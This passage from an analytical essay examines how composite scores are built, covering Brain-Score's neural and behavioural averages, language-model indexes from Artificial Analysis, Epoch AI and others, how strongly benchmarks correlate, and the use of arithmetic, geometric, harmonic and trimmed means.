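*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), a follow-up, put the turning point at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, when the best networks explained about half of the variation in IT responses. Linsley, Feng and Serre tested hundreds of networks from a public library. About 30% of them matched human accuracy, and four exceeded it. EVA-02, a 2023 network that exceeded human accuracy, predicted IT no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019. Among the less accurate networks, accuracy and the amount of training data predicted the neural score, but no design choice predicted it among the more accurate ones.

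Gokce and Schrimpf's plateau and Linsley and colleagues' decline conflict less than they seem to. Gokce and Schrimpf fitted a curve that can flatten but cannot fall, so it could not have shown a decline. Linsley and colleagues drew their trend through the best neural scores at each level of accuracy, so it is weak evidence about typical networks and can depend on a few points. Either way, higher accuracy no longer brings a higher neural score, which is enough to make the two halves of the composite diverge.

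Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, found the opposite. Across 594 vision models, ImageNet accuracy correlated .53 with similarity to human brain scans. They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment, which checks whether the network and the brain treat the same pairs of pictures as similar, without fitting a regression. Alex Williams, a neuroscientist at the Flatiron Institute, argues in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* that the two approaches measure different things. A good regression score means the network contains the information needed to reconstruct the brain's activity, while a method like centred kernel alignment tests whether the two organise that information in the same way.

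The difference in measures can't be the whole explanation. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) tested more than 600 models on eight datasets, from electrode recordings in monkeys to three kinds of recording in people. Neural scores levelled off on all eight, and did so on measures other than regression too. Shen and colleagues also found diminishing returns, and their correlation of .53 over such a wide range of models could coexist with a plateau among the best ones. Shen and colleagues claim that brain similarity keeps growing after accuracy has hit its limit, but a single correlation over the whole range is weak support for that.

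In the 2026 study, the biggest gains in neural scores also came from using more recordings to fit the regression between a network and the brain. Each doubling of the data raised the score by about the same amount, with no change to the network. A low neural score may therefore be partly due to a small experiment. On Brain-Score, the basic V4 and IT benchmarks use 2,560 pictures while those for V1 and V2 use 315, so the average combines scores that are not on quite the same scale, even after the correction for noise. This could partly explain what Ahlert and colleagues saw in V2, though V1 scores weren't low, perhaps because V1 also has several other kinds of metric.

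### Many models tie on neural scores

If neural scores level off, the leading models should have very similar scores. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, using 47 image and video models and brain scans of ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second clips. They counted a model as effectively equivalent to the best one if its average score fell within the best model's 95% confidence interval. Several models met this criterion for most brain areas, including networks with different designs and training, such as one trained on videos and another trained to match pictures with captions. On the regression measure, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did.

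The test for equivalence is lenient because its confidence interval reflects how much the ten people differ from one another, even though every model was tested against the same ten. Comparing two models person by person would cancel those differences and might separate some of the ties. The study also doesn't use Brain-Score's own recordings. Even so, if a neural score barely separates the leading models, a composite that includes it would rank them mostly by their behavioural scores.

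Höfling and colleagues propose a stricter test instead of a different average. Each brain area predicts the activity of the other areas in a characteristic pattern that is very stable from person to person. The test checks whether the part of a model that best matches one area also matches the other areas in that same pattern. Every model did worse than the human brains. The V-JEPA family of video models, which had the highest ordinary scores, did poorly for most areas, and requiring models to do well on both tests sharply reduced the number of candidates. So models that tie on a neural score can differ a lot in other ways, and small differences between neural scores are a poor guide to which model is more like a brain.

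### When other studies use the composite

Ahlert and colleagues thought the choice of average might matter most when researchers correlate brain-likeness with something else. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, correlated it with robustness, meaning how often a network still recognises pictures after an attacker makes tiny changes to them. They cited Ahlert and colleagues as a reason to keep the neural and behavioural averages separate, since a single average can overemphasise behaviour.

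Of the 434 models with scores on Brain-Score, 118 could be tested. The average neural score explained up to 13% of the variation in robustness, and the relationship was significant at all three attack strengths. The average behavioural score was significantly related to robustness only under the weakest attack, where it explained 7.1% of the variation. Results for individual benchmarks varied widely, and many behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness under the stronger attacks.

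The spreads worked out above show what a single average could have done to this result. Suppose a property correlates .36 with the neural half, which is 13% of the variation, and not at all with the behavioural half. Its correlation with the overall score would be

.36 / √(3.75² + 1 + 2 × .385 × 3.75) = .085

so the overall score would explain less than 1% of the variation. A researcher who used only that score would conclude that brain-likeness has nothing to do with the property. The reverse can also happen: anything that goes with behaviour, such as accuracy, will seem to go with brain-likeness in general.

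Even separate averages can mislead, because averaging mixed the benchmarks that best predicted robustness with others that had little or no relation to it. Several of the best predictors involve texture or shape, including V1 and V2 recordings of monkeys looking at textures. Hoak and colleagues also had to drop seven networks whose first stage imitates V1, because the attack software didn't work properly on them. This limits the study, since such networks are especially relevant to whether brain-like vision is more robust.

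### The developers' position

Schrimpf supplied the data and discussed the analysis with Ahlert and colleagues, and his later work comes closest to a reply. Gokce and Schrimpf report the same split between neural and behavioural scores, but treat it as a discovery about how networks scale rather than as a fault in the average. They call for new ways of building brain models, such as training networks partly on neural recordings. On this view the split is useful, because researchers can learn from it that bigger classifiers won't be enough.

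I think that is right, and it is a good argument for publishing both scores, but it doesn't justify giving each of them half the weight. The 2020 case for the platform was that a good model has to explain all the data together, and that the set of benchmarks must keep growing. If one half almost determines the ranking, a model can reach the top without explaining the other half well. Adding more benchmarks won't help if the new behavioural ones agree with the old ones and the new neural ones don't, because models' neural averages would then vary even less.

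Gokce and Schrimpf averaged V1, V2, V4, IT and behaviour equally in their own overall score, so behaviour counted for one fifth instead of the leaderboard's one half. Given the spreads and correlation worked out from Ahlert and colleagues' figures, this weighting would give behaviour an influence of 67% and the neural part 71%, which is nearly balanced. Gokce and Schrimpf don't present it as a correction, and it resembles the scheme Schrimpf and colleagues suggested in 2020, before anyone had published these checks.

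## Do the scores combined in language-model leaderboards pass the same checks?

Language-model leaderboards look like an easier case than Brain-Score, which combines neural and behavioural measures. Most leaderboard tests score a model by how many tasks it gets right, so the scores have nearly a common unit. The organisers still have to choose the tests, put the scores on one scale and handle missing results, and they do this in very different ways.

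### An index with hand-picked weights

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs tests on language models, publishes an Intelligence Index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 (November 2026) is a weighted average over four categories that count for 25% each:

| Category | Component | Weight | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Long office projects |
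| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Workflows across business apps |
| | GDP.pdf | 5% | Questions about long documents |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Changes to open-source software |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Tasks at a computer's command line |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Research tasks at the command line |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Physics problems |
| General | AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | Factual questions |
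| | AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 5% | Avoiding false answers to those questions |
| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Very hard exam questions |

Most of these components are already shares between 0 and 1, but AA-Briefcase is an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. It is based largely on language models' comparisons of two models' work on the same task. The index converts the rating with (Elo − 500)/2000, cut off at 0 and 1. On the usual chess scale, a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven. Here it adds .20 to the component, which is worth 3 points on an index out of 100. If Artificial Analysis had divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would be worth 6 points. The divisor therefore affects how much AA-Briefcase counts, in addition to its 15% weight.

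Removing easy questions has a similar effect. CritPt v2 has 70 problems, and Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts. If two models both solve those 30, a lead of four problems is 5.7 percentage points on the full test but 10 on the remaining 40 problems, so the gap grows by a factor of 1.75 while the test's nominal weight stays at 10%. Dropping these problems is a reasonable fix for a test that has become too easy, but it also gives the test more influence on comparisons between strong models.

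The total can also hide uneven scores across categories. Sebastian Raschka, who tracks the index, lists Mistral Large 4 with a total of 26.0, made up of 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. You can't tell from these numbers alone whether the model is bad at science, because the science tests may be harder for every model. To interpret the average, you would need the other models' category scores and the spread of scores in each category.

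Any check of the index also goes out of date quickly. Artificial Analysis released nine versions in 2026, from 4.0 in January to 5.0.1 in November. The change from 4.3.2 to 5.0 moved 40% of the weight to three new tests, though one is a cleaned-up version of a test it replaced. Correlations from September would be weak evidence about the November average.

Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, so a model is more often missing results for some questions within a test than its score for the whole test. On GDP.pdf, the company counts errors and missing attempts as zero. Of HLE-Diamond's 1,000 questions, 272 include images, and models that can't read images get only the text but are graded on all 1,000. A model that would have answered half of the image questions correctly if it could see the images loses up to 13.6 points on the test and 1.4 on the index, which could put it behind a close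 rival. This is fair if the index is meant to show what a model can do for a user, but odd for an index that the company describes as primarily text-based.

The methodology gives no derivation for the 25% category weights. Artificial Analysis also has indexes for particular fields, and its *Capability Indexes Methodology* weights each capability by how often it appears in real tasks in that field. This is closer to the earlier example of a firm with 1,000 tasks. The Finance & Accounting Index gives 30% to agentic knowledge work and 25% to business knowledge. These weights are based on a workload, but the scores still lack a common unit, because the 30% goes to AA-Briefcase, which is scored with a rescaled Elo rating.

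### An index that learns its weights

Epoch AI, a research group, doesn't choose weights for its Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a version of item response theory, which comes from educational testing and can compare students who sat different exams. The approach comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

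p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the observed scores, then rescales the capabilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and gives index values for 264 models. Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero, and corrects for known errors by dividing a score by the share of questions without them. In the first version of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, 43% of the questions in the three easier tiers had errors, so a raw score of .30 there becomes .30/.57 = .53. Brain-Score similarly divides scores by a noise ceiling.

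If a model has run in several settings, Epoch AI keeps the model's best score on each benchmark. This is meant to capture the upper end of what a model can do, but it favors models that people have tested more often. If each run has a random error with a standard deviation of two points, the better of two runs is about one point too high on average.

The fitted index handles missing scores much better than a plain average does. Epoch AI's example uses two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes: .08 for WeirdML and .21 for ARC-AGI. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on the first and 25% on the second. If one developer runs only WeirdML and another runs both, two models with this capability would average 39% and 32%, but the fitted index would put both near 140. Leaving out a hard test therefore no longer helps a model, as it helped SqueezeNet in the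 2018 Brain-Score table. Developers can still help their models by leaving out surprisingly bad results, and 14 of the 59 benchmarks rely on scores that developers report themselves.

You can also work out how much each score counts. The curve rises at a rate of αp(1 − p), and Epoch AI assumes that the noise has a variance of 4σ²p(1 − p), where σ is the benchmark's noise at a score of 50%. Squaring the first and dividing by the second gives the approximate amount of information that a score carries about the model's capability:

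α²p(1 − p) / 4σ²

How much a benchmark affects a model's index depends partly on p(1 − p), where p is the model's score. This product is largest at a score of 50% and only about a fifth as large at 95%, so a benchmark that a model has almost mastered hardly affects its index. This explains why Epoch AI requires each model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%. The benchmark's slope matters even more, because information grows with the square of the slope. With equal noise and equal scores, ARC-AGI, with a slope of .21, would carry about seven times as much information as WeirdML, with a slope of .08.

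That factor of seven comes from the fitted slopes and noise levels, not from anyone's choice. A benchmark whose scores closely follow the general pattern tends to get a steep slope or a low noise level, while one that ranks models in its own way tends to get a shallow slope or a high noise level, and so very little weight. The method therefore treats disagreement as noise. That is right if all the benchmarks measure one trait, as the five kitchen scales did, but wrong if one of them measures a separate ability that matters. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low index despite being very capable in its own field.

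### An index that rewards wide gaps at the top

Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, describes a third kind of composite, a system from Commonwealth Bank of Australia that combines 452 public benchmarks for 288 models. Hudson rejects averaging raw scores because their ranges differ too much across benchmarks. Leading models score between .5 and .8 on GPQA, a test of expert science questions, but all score close to .95 on HellaSwag, an older test of everyday common sense.

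The system instead compares models in pairs on each benchmark, and gives the benchmark a weight of

discrimination × coverage × recency

Discrimination is the spread of scores among the ten best models of the past 12 months. Coverage is the share of recent models that have a score, and recency is higher when the newest models have scores. Each factor runs from 0 to 1 and the weight is their product, so a benchmark with .9, .2 and .3 gets a weight of .054. Hudson doesn't fill in missing scores, and benchmarks with fewer than three recent models get no weight.

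Standardising gives every metric the same spread, while Hudson's formula gives more weight to benchmarks on which the leaders differ more. This removes saturated tests without anyone having to decide when a test is saturated. But random error also makes scores differ. On a test with 50 questions, ten models that would each get 70% in the long run would have scores with a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, purely by chance. A short, noisy test can therefore appear to separate models well. Estimating each benchmark's reliability first, as with Brain-Score's metrics, would help to distinguish real differences from random error.

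### Capability scores mostly move together

Language-model benchmarks correlate with each other far more strongly than Brain-Score's metrics do. Epoch AI compared the model rankings from its benchmarks and found a median correlation of .73, against an average of about .2 for Brain-Score. The median was .79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and .68 for those in different categories. The write-up says in one place that there were 17 benchmarks and in another that there were 15. Some pairs shared only five models, so a single correlation means little, but a median over so many pairs is less likely to be due to chance.

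In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first principal component of the index's data captures about half of the variance. Its largest weights are all positive and fairly similar, so it looks like a measure of general ability. A second component was of borderline significance in a parallel analysis, which compares the components with those from random data of the same shape. This component gives positive weight to tests of computer use and office tasks, and negative weight to some tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence "Claudiness".

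The first component captures half of the variance, which is less than the median correlation of .73 would suggest. If all 17 benchmarks correlated .73 with each other, it would capture about 75%, whereas a share of one half implies an average correlation of around .5. The figures don't contradict each other, because the two analyses use different benchmarks and treat the scores differently. The share may even overstate the real agreement between benchmarks, because Epoch AI filled the gaps in the table with values based on the most similar rows.

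Other studies have found different numbers of dimensions. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 analysis by Burnell and colleagues, which found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), with one by Ilic from the same year, which found only one. It attributes such conflicts partly to sets of tests that cover too few of the abilities models might have. Factor analysis can't reveal a dimension that no test in the table measures.

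The highest figure comes from cybersecurity. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), Berriche, Shalby and colleagues ran ten models on 23 tasks from eight benchmarks, and the first component explained 95.25% of the variance. The models ranged from 8-billion-parameter specialists to GPT-5.4, so large gaps between weak and strong models were almost guaranteed.

Some of this agreement can also come from how the tests are run. Berriche and colleagues found that a single choice in the test software could change a model's score by more than 80 points. For example, RedSage-Bench cut off each response at the first line break, and Qwen3.6 wrote a line break before reaching its answer. Fixing this raised the model's score by 85.9 points. If a problem like this lowers a model's scores on several tests, the consistently low scores will appear to reflect its ability.

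### Why do the scores move together?

The analysis of Claudiness offers two explanations for why models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all those tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. The scores would look much the same in both worlds.

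In the deep world, the average measures one trait better than any single test does. In the contingent world, it mostly summarises where developers have spent their effort, and a developer who stopped working on mathematics would break the correlation even if the tests stayed the same. Epoch AI takes the existence of Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic has concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't turn out to be exceptional at advanced mathematics. One test would be to see whether an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for follows the general pattern, but Epoch AI points out that this is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models saw in training.

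A third explanation is the wide range of models, which also inflated Brain-Score's correlations in 2018. Models released years apart rank in much the same order on almost any test. Epoch AI gives the example of METR Time Horizons, which measures the length of tasks an AI agent can complete. Its results run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Epoch AI notes elsewhere that such a wide range helps explain high correlations on benchmarks where current models do differ.

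### Tests of the same ability can disagree

If the common factor were all that mattered, two tests of the same ability should rank models almost identically. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built a tool that searches 70,000 benchmark questions for those relevant to a given use, such as solving puzzles. They ranked eight models on an established test for that use and on the questions the tool found. Smaller samples give less stable rankings, so they also measured how closely the established test agreed with random subsets of itself, and how much lower its agreement with the new questions was.

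For some uses it hardly fell, and for others the order partly reversed. Models at the top of a multiple-choice test of Hindu knowledge ranked near the bottom on HellaSwag questions about Hinduism, where the model picks the best continuation of a text. Diddee and colleagues identify three causes. The two sets may score answers differently, they may define the ability differently (one may count tracking colours in a row of objects as a puzzle, and the other helping someone with a crossword), or one may test knowledge of facts while the other tests applying them.

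The comparison covers only eight models, and the tool's questions did not always match the topic well. Human judges gave the questions for the established tests an average relevance of .58 out of 1, and the comparison includes any use that reached .5. Some of the disagreement therefore probably comes from questions that were only loosely on topic. The evidence that scoring differences contribute is stronger, because other studies found the same cause independently. Berriche and colleagues compared two pairs of cybersecurity tasks, each pair meant to measure the same skill, and found Kendall's tau of only .29 and .24. A tau of .29 means the two tasks put about 64% of pairs of models in the same order. The disagreement came largely from differences in whether the tests gave partial credit and accepted alternative names for the same thing.

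*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* used regression to separate the effects of a shared concept and a shared answer format on the correlations between benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Both predicted a higher correlation, but format had twice the effect (.275 against .138). When the study distinguished only between benchmarks that use a language model as judge and all the others, the effect of the concept disappeared. Some of the agreement among the tests in an index with many judge-scored tests may therefore come from the judges.

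A single benchmark is itself an average, with weights that nobody set deliberately. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduces BenchHub, which labels 839,000 questions from 54 benchmarks by subject, skill and other features. Of the English questions, 65.1% fall outside the subjects their benchmark advertises. Humanities and social science make up more than half of MMLU, a popular general-knowledge test, while science and technology make up 76.1% of its Korean counterpart. A model that does well on MMLU and badly on the Korean test may be better at humanities than at science, rather than better at English than at Korean.

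The BenchHub study then tested 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 32,954 English questions. It looked at pairs whose overall accuracy differed by no more than five points, and found a median difference of 1.24. Within categories, the same pairs differed much more:

| Way of dividing the questions | Median gap between the two models, averaged over categories |
|---|---|
| Subject | 4.70 points |
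| Skill | 5.02 points |
| Cultural specificity | 4.49 points |

These gaps are measured without regard to which model is ahead, so they can never be smaller than the overall difference when the categories are weighted as in the total, and random error adds to them. But the questions have only two labels for cultural specificity, general and local, so each label probably covers thousands of questions, and chance alone would then produce a gap of about a point. To differ by 1.24 overall and by 4.49 within the two categories, one model has to be clearly ahead on general questions and the other on local ones. The study also found that 29.5% of all model pairs changed order between science questions and those on art and sports. The category scores are far more useful than the total for choosing between two close models.

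### Does the common factor hold among the strongest models?

The high correlations were computed across models from several years. Applying the range formula in reverse gives a rough estimate for current models alone. If two benchmarks correlate .73 over the full range, they should correlate about .47 in a group with half the spread and .34 in a group with a third of it.

The choice of weights then matters more. Changing the weights of two standardised benchmarks from equal to 80% and 20% gives a composite that correlates .97 with the old one if the benchmarks correlate .73, but .92 if they correlate .34. These are predictions from a formula, and Epoch AI's median doesn't isolate the strongest models. The formula would be wrong if the relationship between benchmarks changed among the strongest models, for example because they all scored close to the maximum on one benchmark.

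*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* provides some evidence for narrower groups of models. It repeated its analysis separately for the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released after, and the main findings held in both halves, so release date can't be the only explanation for them. But the sample includes models with half a billion to 685 billion parameters, so each half probably still mixes very weak models with very strong ones.

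Benchmarks agree less for AI agents, which plan and use tools over many steps. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of six agent benchmarks whose rankings correlated between .32 and .85. It also describes a 149-team contest whose organisers compared public rankings with rankings on hidden tasks. The correlation was .69 for the 20 teams compared on planning and −.13 for the 13 compared on carrying out tasks. With only 13 teams, the second correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −.64 to .45. Even so, a benchmark whose rankings don't hold on new tasks of the same kind is a poor candidate for any average, even if its public rankings correlate well with those of other benchmarks.

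A strong common factor therefore justifies using the index to show that models have improved since 2023, because almost any choice of weights would show the same trend. It gives little support for ranking the top five models, because they are close on the common factor and their order depends on what the benchmarks don't share.

### Safety doesn't behave like capability

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* also covered 39 safety benchmarks. Rankings on tests of the same safety concept often correlated weakly, and for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content the correlations were frequently zero or negative. The rankings in a leaderboard's bias column would therefore vary considerably with the test used. The study doesn't conclude that the tests are bad, since safety can depend on the task, the user and the standard people apply.

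Some safety tests seem to measure capability instead. In the bias test BBQ, for example, a model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by .15. Commercial developers often report BBQ as their only measure of bias, but averaging it into a composite score would give more weight to reasoning.

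Scores on tests of privacy and unsafe behaviour also had strong negative correlations with capability, so the researchers had to reverse them before fitting a shared trait. Anyone who adds such scores to an average has to check first whether higher or lower is better.

A safety test that really is independent of capability would have the opposite problem. Suppose a leaderboard averages ten standardised capability tests that correlate .73 with one another, plus one safety test that correlates with none of them. Each test has a nominal weight of 9%. By the formula for influence, each capability test accounts for 75% of the variation in the average and the safety test for 1.3%. The leaderboard would include safety, but the safety score would hardly affect the ranking.

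Giving safety half of the weight would raise its influence to 57%, but a model could still make up for a low safety score with high scores on other tests, because a plain average allows this at any weight. Hudson's scheme would make it even harder for such a test to count. He notes that a niche test highly relevant to finance, such as one on compliance, would lose weight because few developers report it.

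### Honesty, cost and speed

The Artificial Analysis index includes one component that is closer to honesty than to capability. AA-Omniscience has 3,000 factual questions and measures both accuracy and how often the model hallucinates, meaning that it gives a false answer when it could have declined. Accuracy has a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate 5%, so a two-point drop in hallucination counts as much as a one-point gain in accuracy. A model that declined every question would get nothing for accuracy and the full 5 points for not hallucinating. These weights may suit a general user, but a hospital and a trivia app would presumably want different ones.

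AutomationBench-AA penalises bad behaviour more strictly. Each task has objectives that the model must achieve and guardrails that it must not break, and breaking one guardrail reduces the score for that task to zero, however well the model does on the objectives. But the test counts for only 5% of the index, so a model that broke a guardrail on every task would lose at most 5 points, which it could make up on other tests.

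Artificial Analysis reports cost and speed separately instead of averaging them into the index. An example from Patel and colleagues supports this choice. On ten industrial maintenance scenarios, an agent that looked up documents once was 50% to 68% accurate and took 9 to 20 seconds. An agent that searched in several steps was about 90% accurate, but took around two minutes and used 4.5 to 10 times as many tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. An engineer whose machine is on fire would choose differently from one writing next year's maintenance plan, but a composite that included speed would have to weigh seconds against accuracy the same way for both.

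## Does another way of combining the scores solve the problem?

A different formula can fix some faults of the plain mean. Some alternatives still use the size of the scores, but rescale, trim or multiply them. Others use only each metric's ranking of the models. Changing the formula also changes how large a gain on one metric makes up for a given loss on another.

### Rescaling each metric

Min-max scaling gives the lowest score on each metric the value 0 and the highest the value 1:

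s′ = (s − min) / (max − min)

On the 2018 Brain-Score table, this makes the standard deviations nearly equal, at .23 for V4, .24 for IT and .27 for behaviour. Behaviour's influence on the composite falls from .92 to .65, and V4's rises from .06 to .23. Standardising gives similar influences, .60 for behaviour and .27 for V4.

Both rescaling methods depend on which models are in the table, so adding a model can change the order of two others. PNASNet ranks just above VGG-19 under the plain mean but below it under both methods. Suppose someone adds a network with average scores on IT and behaviour and a V4 score of .600, a little below the current lowest of .613. The V4 range grows from .059 to .072 and the standard deviation grows by about a fifth, so differences on V4 count for less. PNASNet then moves back above VGG-19 under both methods.

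Min-max scaling is more sensitive to outliers than standardising, because a single extreme score sets the whole range. One network that scored .400 on V4 would shrink the other networks' differences on that metric to about a fifth of their size, regardless of how many networks were in the table. Standardising would shrink them to about a quarter with 25 networks, but only to about two thirds with 241. When Ahlert and colleagues reranked Brain-Score, they found that outliers are still a problem for standardised scores.

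You can avoid the shifting scale by fixing the reference points. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers do this for Atari video games, a standard test for AI agents that learn by trial and error. On each game, an agent that plays at random gets 0 and an average human gets 1, and these reference points stay the same when a new agent is added. A leaderboard could likewise use fixed means and standard deviations from a reference set of models.

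However, fixed reference points also affect how much each game counts. Suppose a random agent gets 10 points in some game, a human gets 30, and a new agent finds a trick that earns 1,010. The new agent's normalised score is (1,010 − 10)/(30 − 10) = 50. In an average over 26 games, that one game contributes 1.9, nearly twice the average score of an agent that plays all 26 games as well as a human.

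### Leaving out the extreme scores

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean for this reason. You pool an algorithm's normalised scores from every run on every game, drop the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest. With ten runs on each of 26 games, that means averaging the middle 130 of 260 scores.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" was mainly concerned with noise. Training the same algorithm twice can give quite different agents, and most papers report only three to ten runs. The study trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew small samples of those runs to see what a paper with few runs would have reported. Papers often used the median over games because a few huge scores can't distort it. But with the median, it took about 25 runs to reliably detect a 25% improvement, and about 100 runs to detect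 a 10% improvement. The interquartile mean needed fewer runs. An agent could also score zero on nearly half the games without changing its median.

Trimming makes sense when an extreme score is probably luck or a quirk of the scale. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, trims scores from repeated training runs of the same method. But when the components measure different things, an extreme score may be the one that matters most. On a leaderboard with seven capability tests and one safety test, the interquartile mean drops each model's two lowest scores, so a model could fail the safety test completely without lowering its combined score.

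Trimming also requires a common scale. In the 2018 table, all 25 networks score highest on V4, next on IT and lowest on behaviour because of how each metric works. The median of the three raw scores is therefore always the IT score, so a leaderboard that used the median would rank the networks on IT alone.

### Multiplying instead of adding

The geometric mean multiplies the k scores together and takes the kth root. Its advantage is that the units of each metric don't affect the ranking. Dividing one metric by its noise ceiling, for example, changes every model's composite by the same factor, so the order stays the same. Inception-v4 ranks ahead of NASNet-Large under the geometric mean however the scores are corrected, whereas their order under the plain mean depended on the correction.

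Computer engineers have argued about the geometric mean for forty years, because they also need to summarise a machine's speed on several programs. In 1986, Fleming and Wallace's *How not to lie with statistics* recommended it for results divided by those of a reference machine. Suppose Computer 1 runs two programs in 1 and 1,000 seconds, and Computer 2 runs them in 10 and 100. Dividing Computer 2's times by Computer 1's gives 10 and 0.1, which average 5.05, so Computer 2 looks about five times slower. Dividing the other way also gives an average of 5.05, so Computer 1 looks about five times slower. The geometric mean of the ratios is 1 in both cases.

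The two machines are not equally fast, though, and that was the objection of Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*. He used these machines and a third one. Each program performs 100 million operations, and speeds are in millions of operations per second:

| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1, seconds | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Program 2, seconds | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
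| Total, seconds | 1,001 | 110 | 40 |
| Arithmetic mean of speeds | 50.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean of speeds | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Harmonic mean of speeds | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

Computer 1 takes 25 times as long as Computer 3 to finish the work, yet its arithmetic mean score is ten times as high. Computers 1 and 2 have the same geometric mean, although one takes nine times as long as the other. Only the harmonic mean, which divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals, agrees with the total time. When each program does the same amount of work, it equals total operations divided by total seconds. Smith called the geometric mean consistent but "consistently wrong". In an example he took from Fleming and Wallace's own paper, one processor is the slowest of three by weighted time but the fastest by weighted geometric mean.

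Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, argues that the right mean depends on what you want to maximise. If you care about absolute changes in some quantity, he recommends the arithmetic mean when your measurement is directly proportional to it and the harmonic mean when it is inversely proportional, with weights for the amount of work. If you care about relative changes, so that doubling the speed of any program is equally good, he recommends the geometric mean. He thinks that Smith assumed the programs run one after another, as in a fixed workload, and that a benchmark suite usually isn't a fixed workload.

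The right choice of mean seems to depend on what the combined score is for, and that choice can change which machine ranks higher. Nematallah compared over 9,000 machines and found that the arithmetic and harmonic means mostly agree, but in one close pair the machine with the slightly lower arithmetic mean had a harmonic mean 19% higher than the other's.

The same question arises in recent AI benchmarks that measure speed. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) uses the geometric mean to compare the speed of bug fixes from different sources. None of the fixes is a more natural reference than the others, so the result shouldn't depend on which one goes in the denominator. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how much AI agents can speed up programs, reports several summaries. Hy4-Preview has the highest geometric mean speed-up, 2.13 times, but GPT-6 Astra reaches a target speed-up most often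 and leads on the benchmark's main score, which gives the same order as a harmonic mean.

The geometric and harmonic means can rank two agents differently. For example, an agent that makes one program 16 times faster and leaves another unchanged has a geometric mean speedup of 4 and a harmonic mean speedup of 1.9. An agent that makes both programs three times faster has a speedup of 3 on both means. If the programs originally took equally long, the second agent saves more time.

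For scores like Brain-Score's, the geometric mean would make behaviour's dominance worse, because it depends on percentage differences between scores. The spread of behavioural scores is four times that of V4 scores in raw points, but about eight times when each spread is measured relative to its average score.

The geometric mean's ranking also depends on where each scale starts, while the plain mean's ranking does not. Suppose two tests have four options per question, so guessing earns .25 on average. Model A scores .90 and .30, and Model B scores .60 and .44. The geometric means are .52 for A and .51 for B, so A leads. Many leaderboards correct for guessing by subtracting .25 and dividing by .75. After that correction, the geometric means are .24 for A and .34 for B, so B leads. A has the higher plain mean both before and after the correction.

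In a geometric mean, a single score of zero makes the composite zero, and scores close to zero can dominate it. This limits how far high scores can make up for low ones, which is sometimes welcome, but it also gives great weight to small differences near the bottom of a scale. *Assessing the Effectiveness of (Parallel) Branch-and-bound Algorithms* (2021) describes the standard remedy in research on optimisation software, where easy problems take a fraction of a second. You add a constant to every value, take the geometric mean and subtract the constant again. With a constant of 10 seconds, a solver that takes 0.01 seconds instead of 1 gains about 10% on that problem instead of a factor of 100. But the constant is in seconds, so the result depends on the units again.

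### Using only the order of the models

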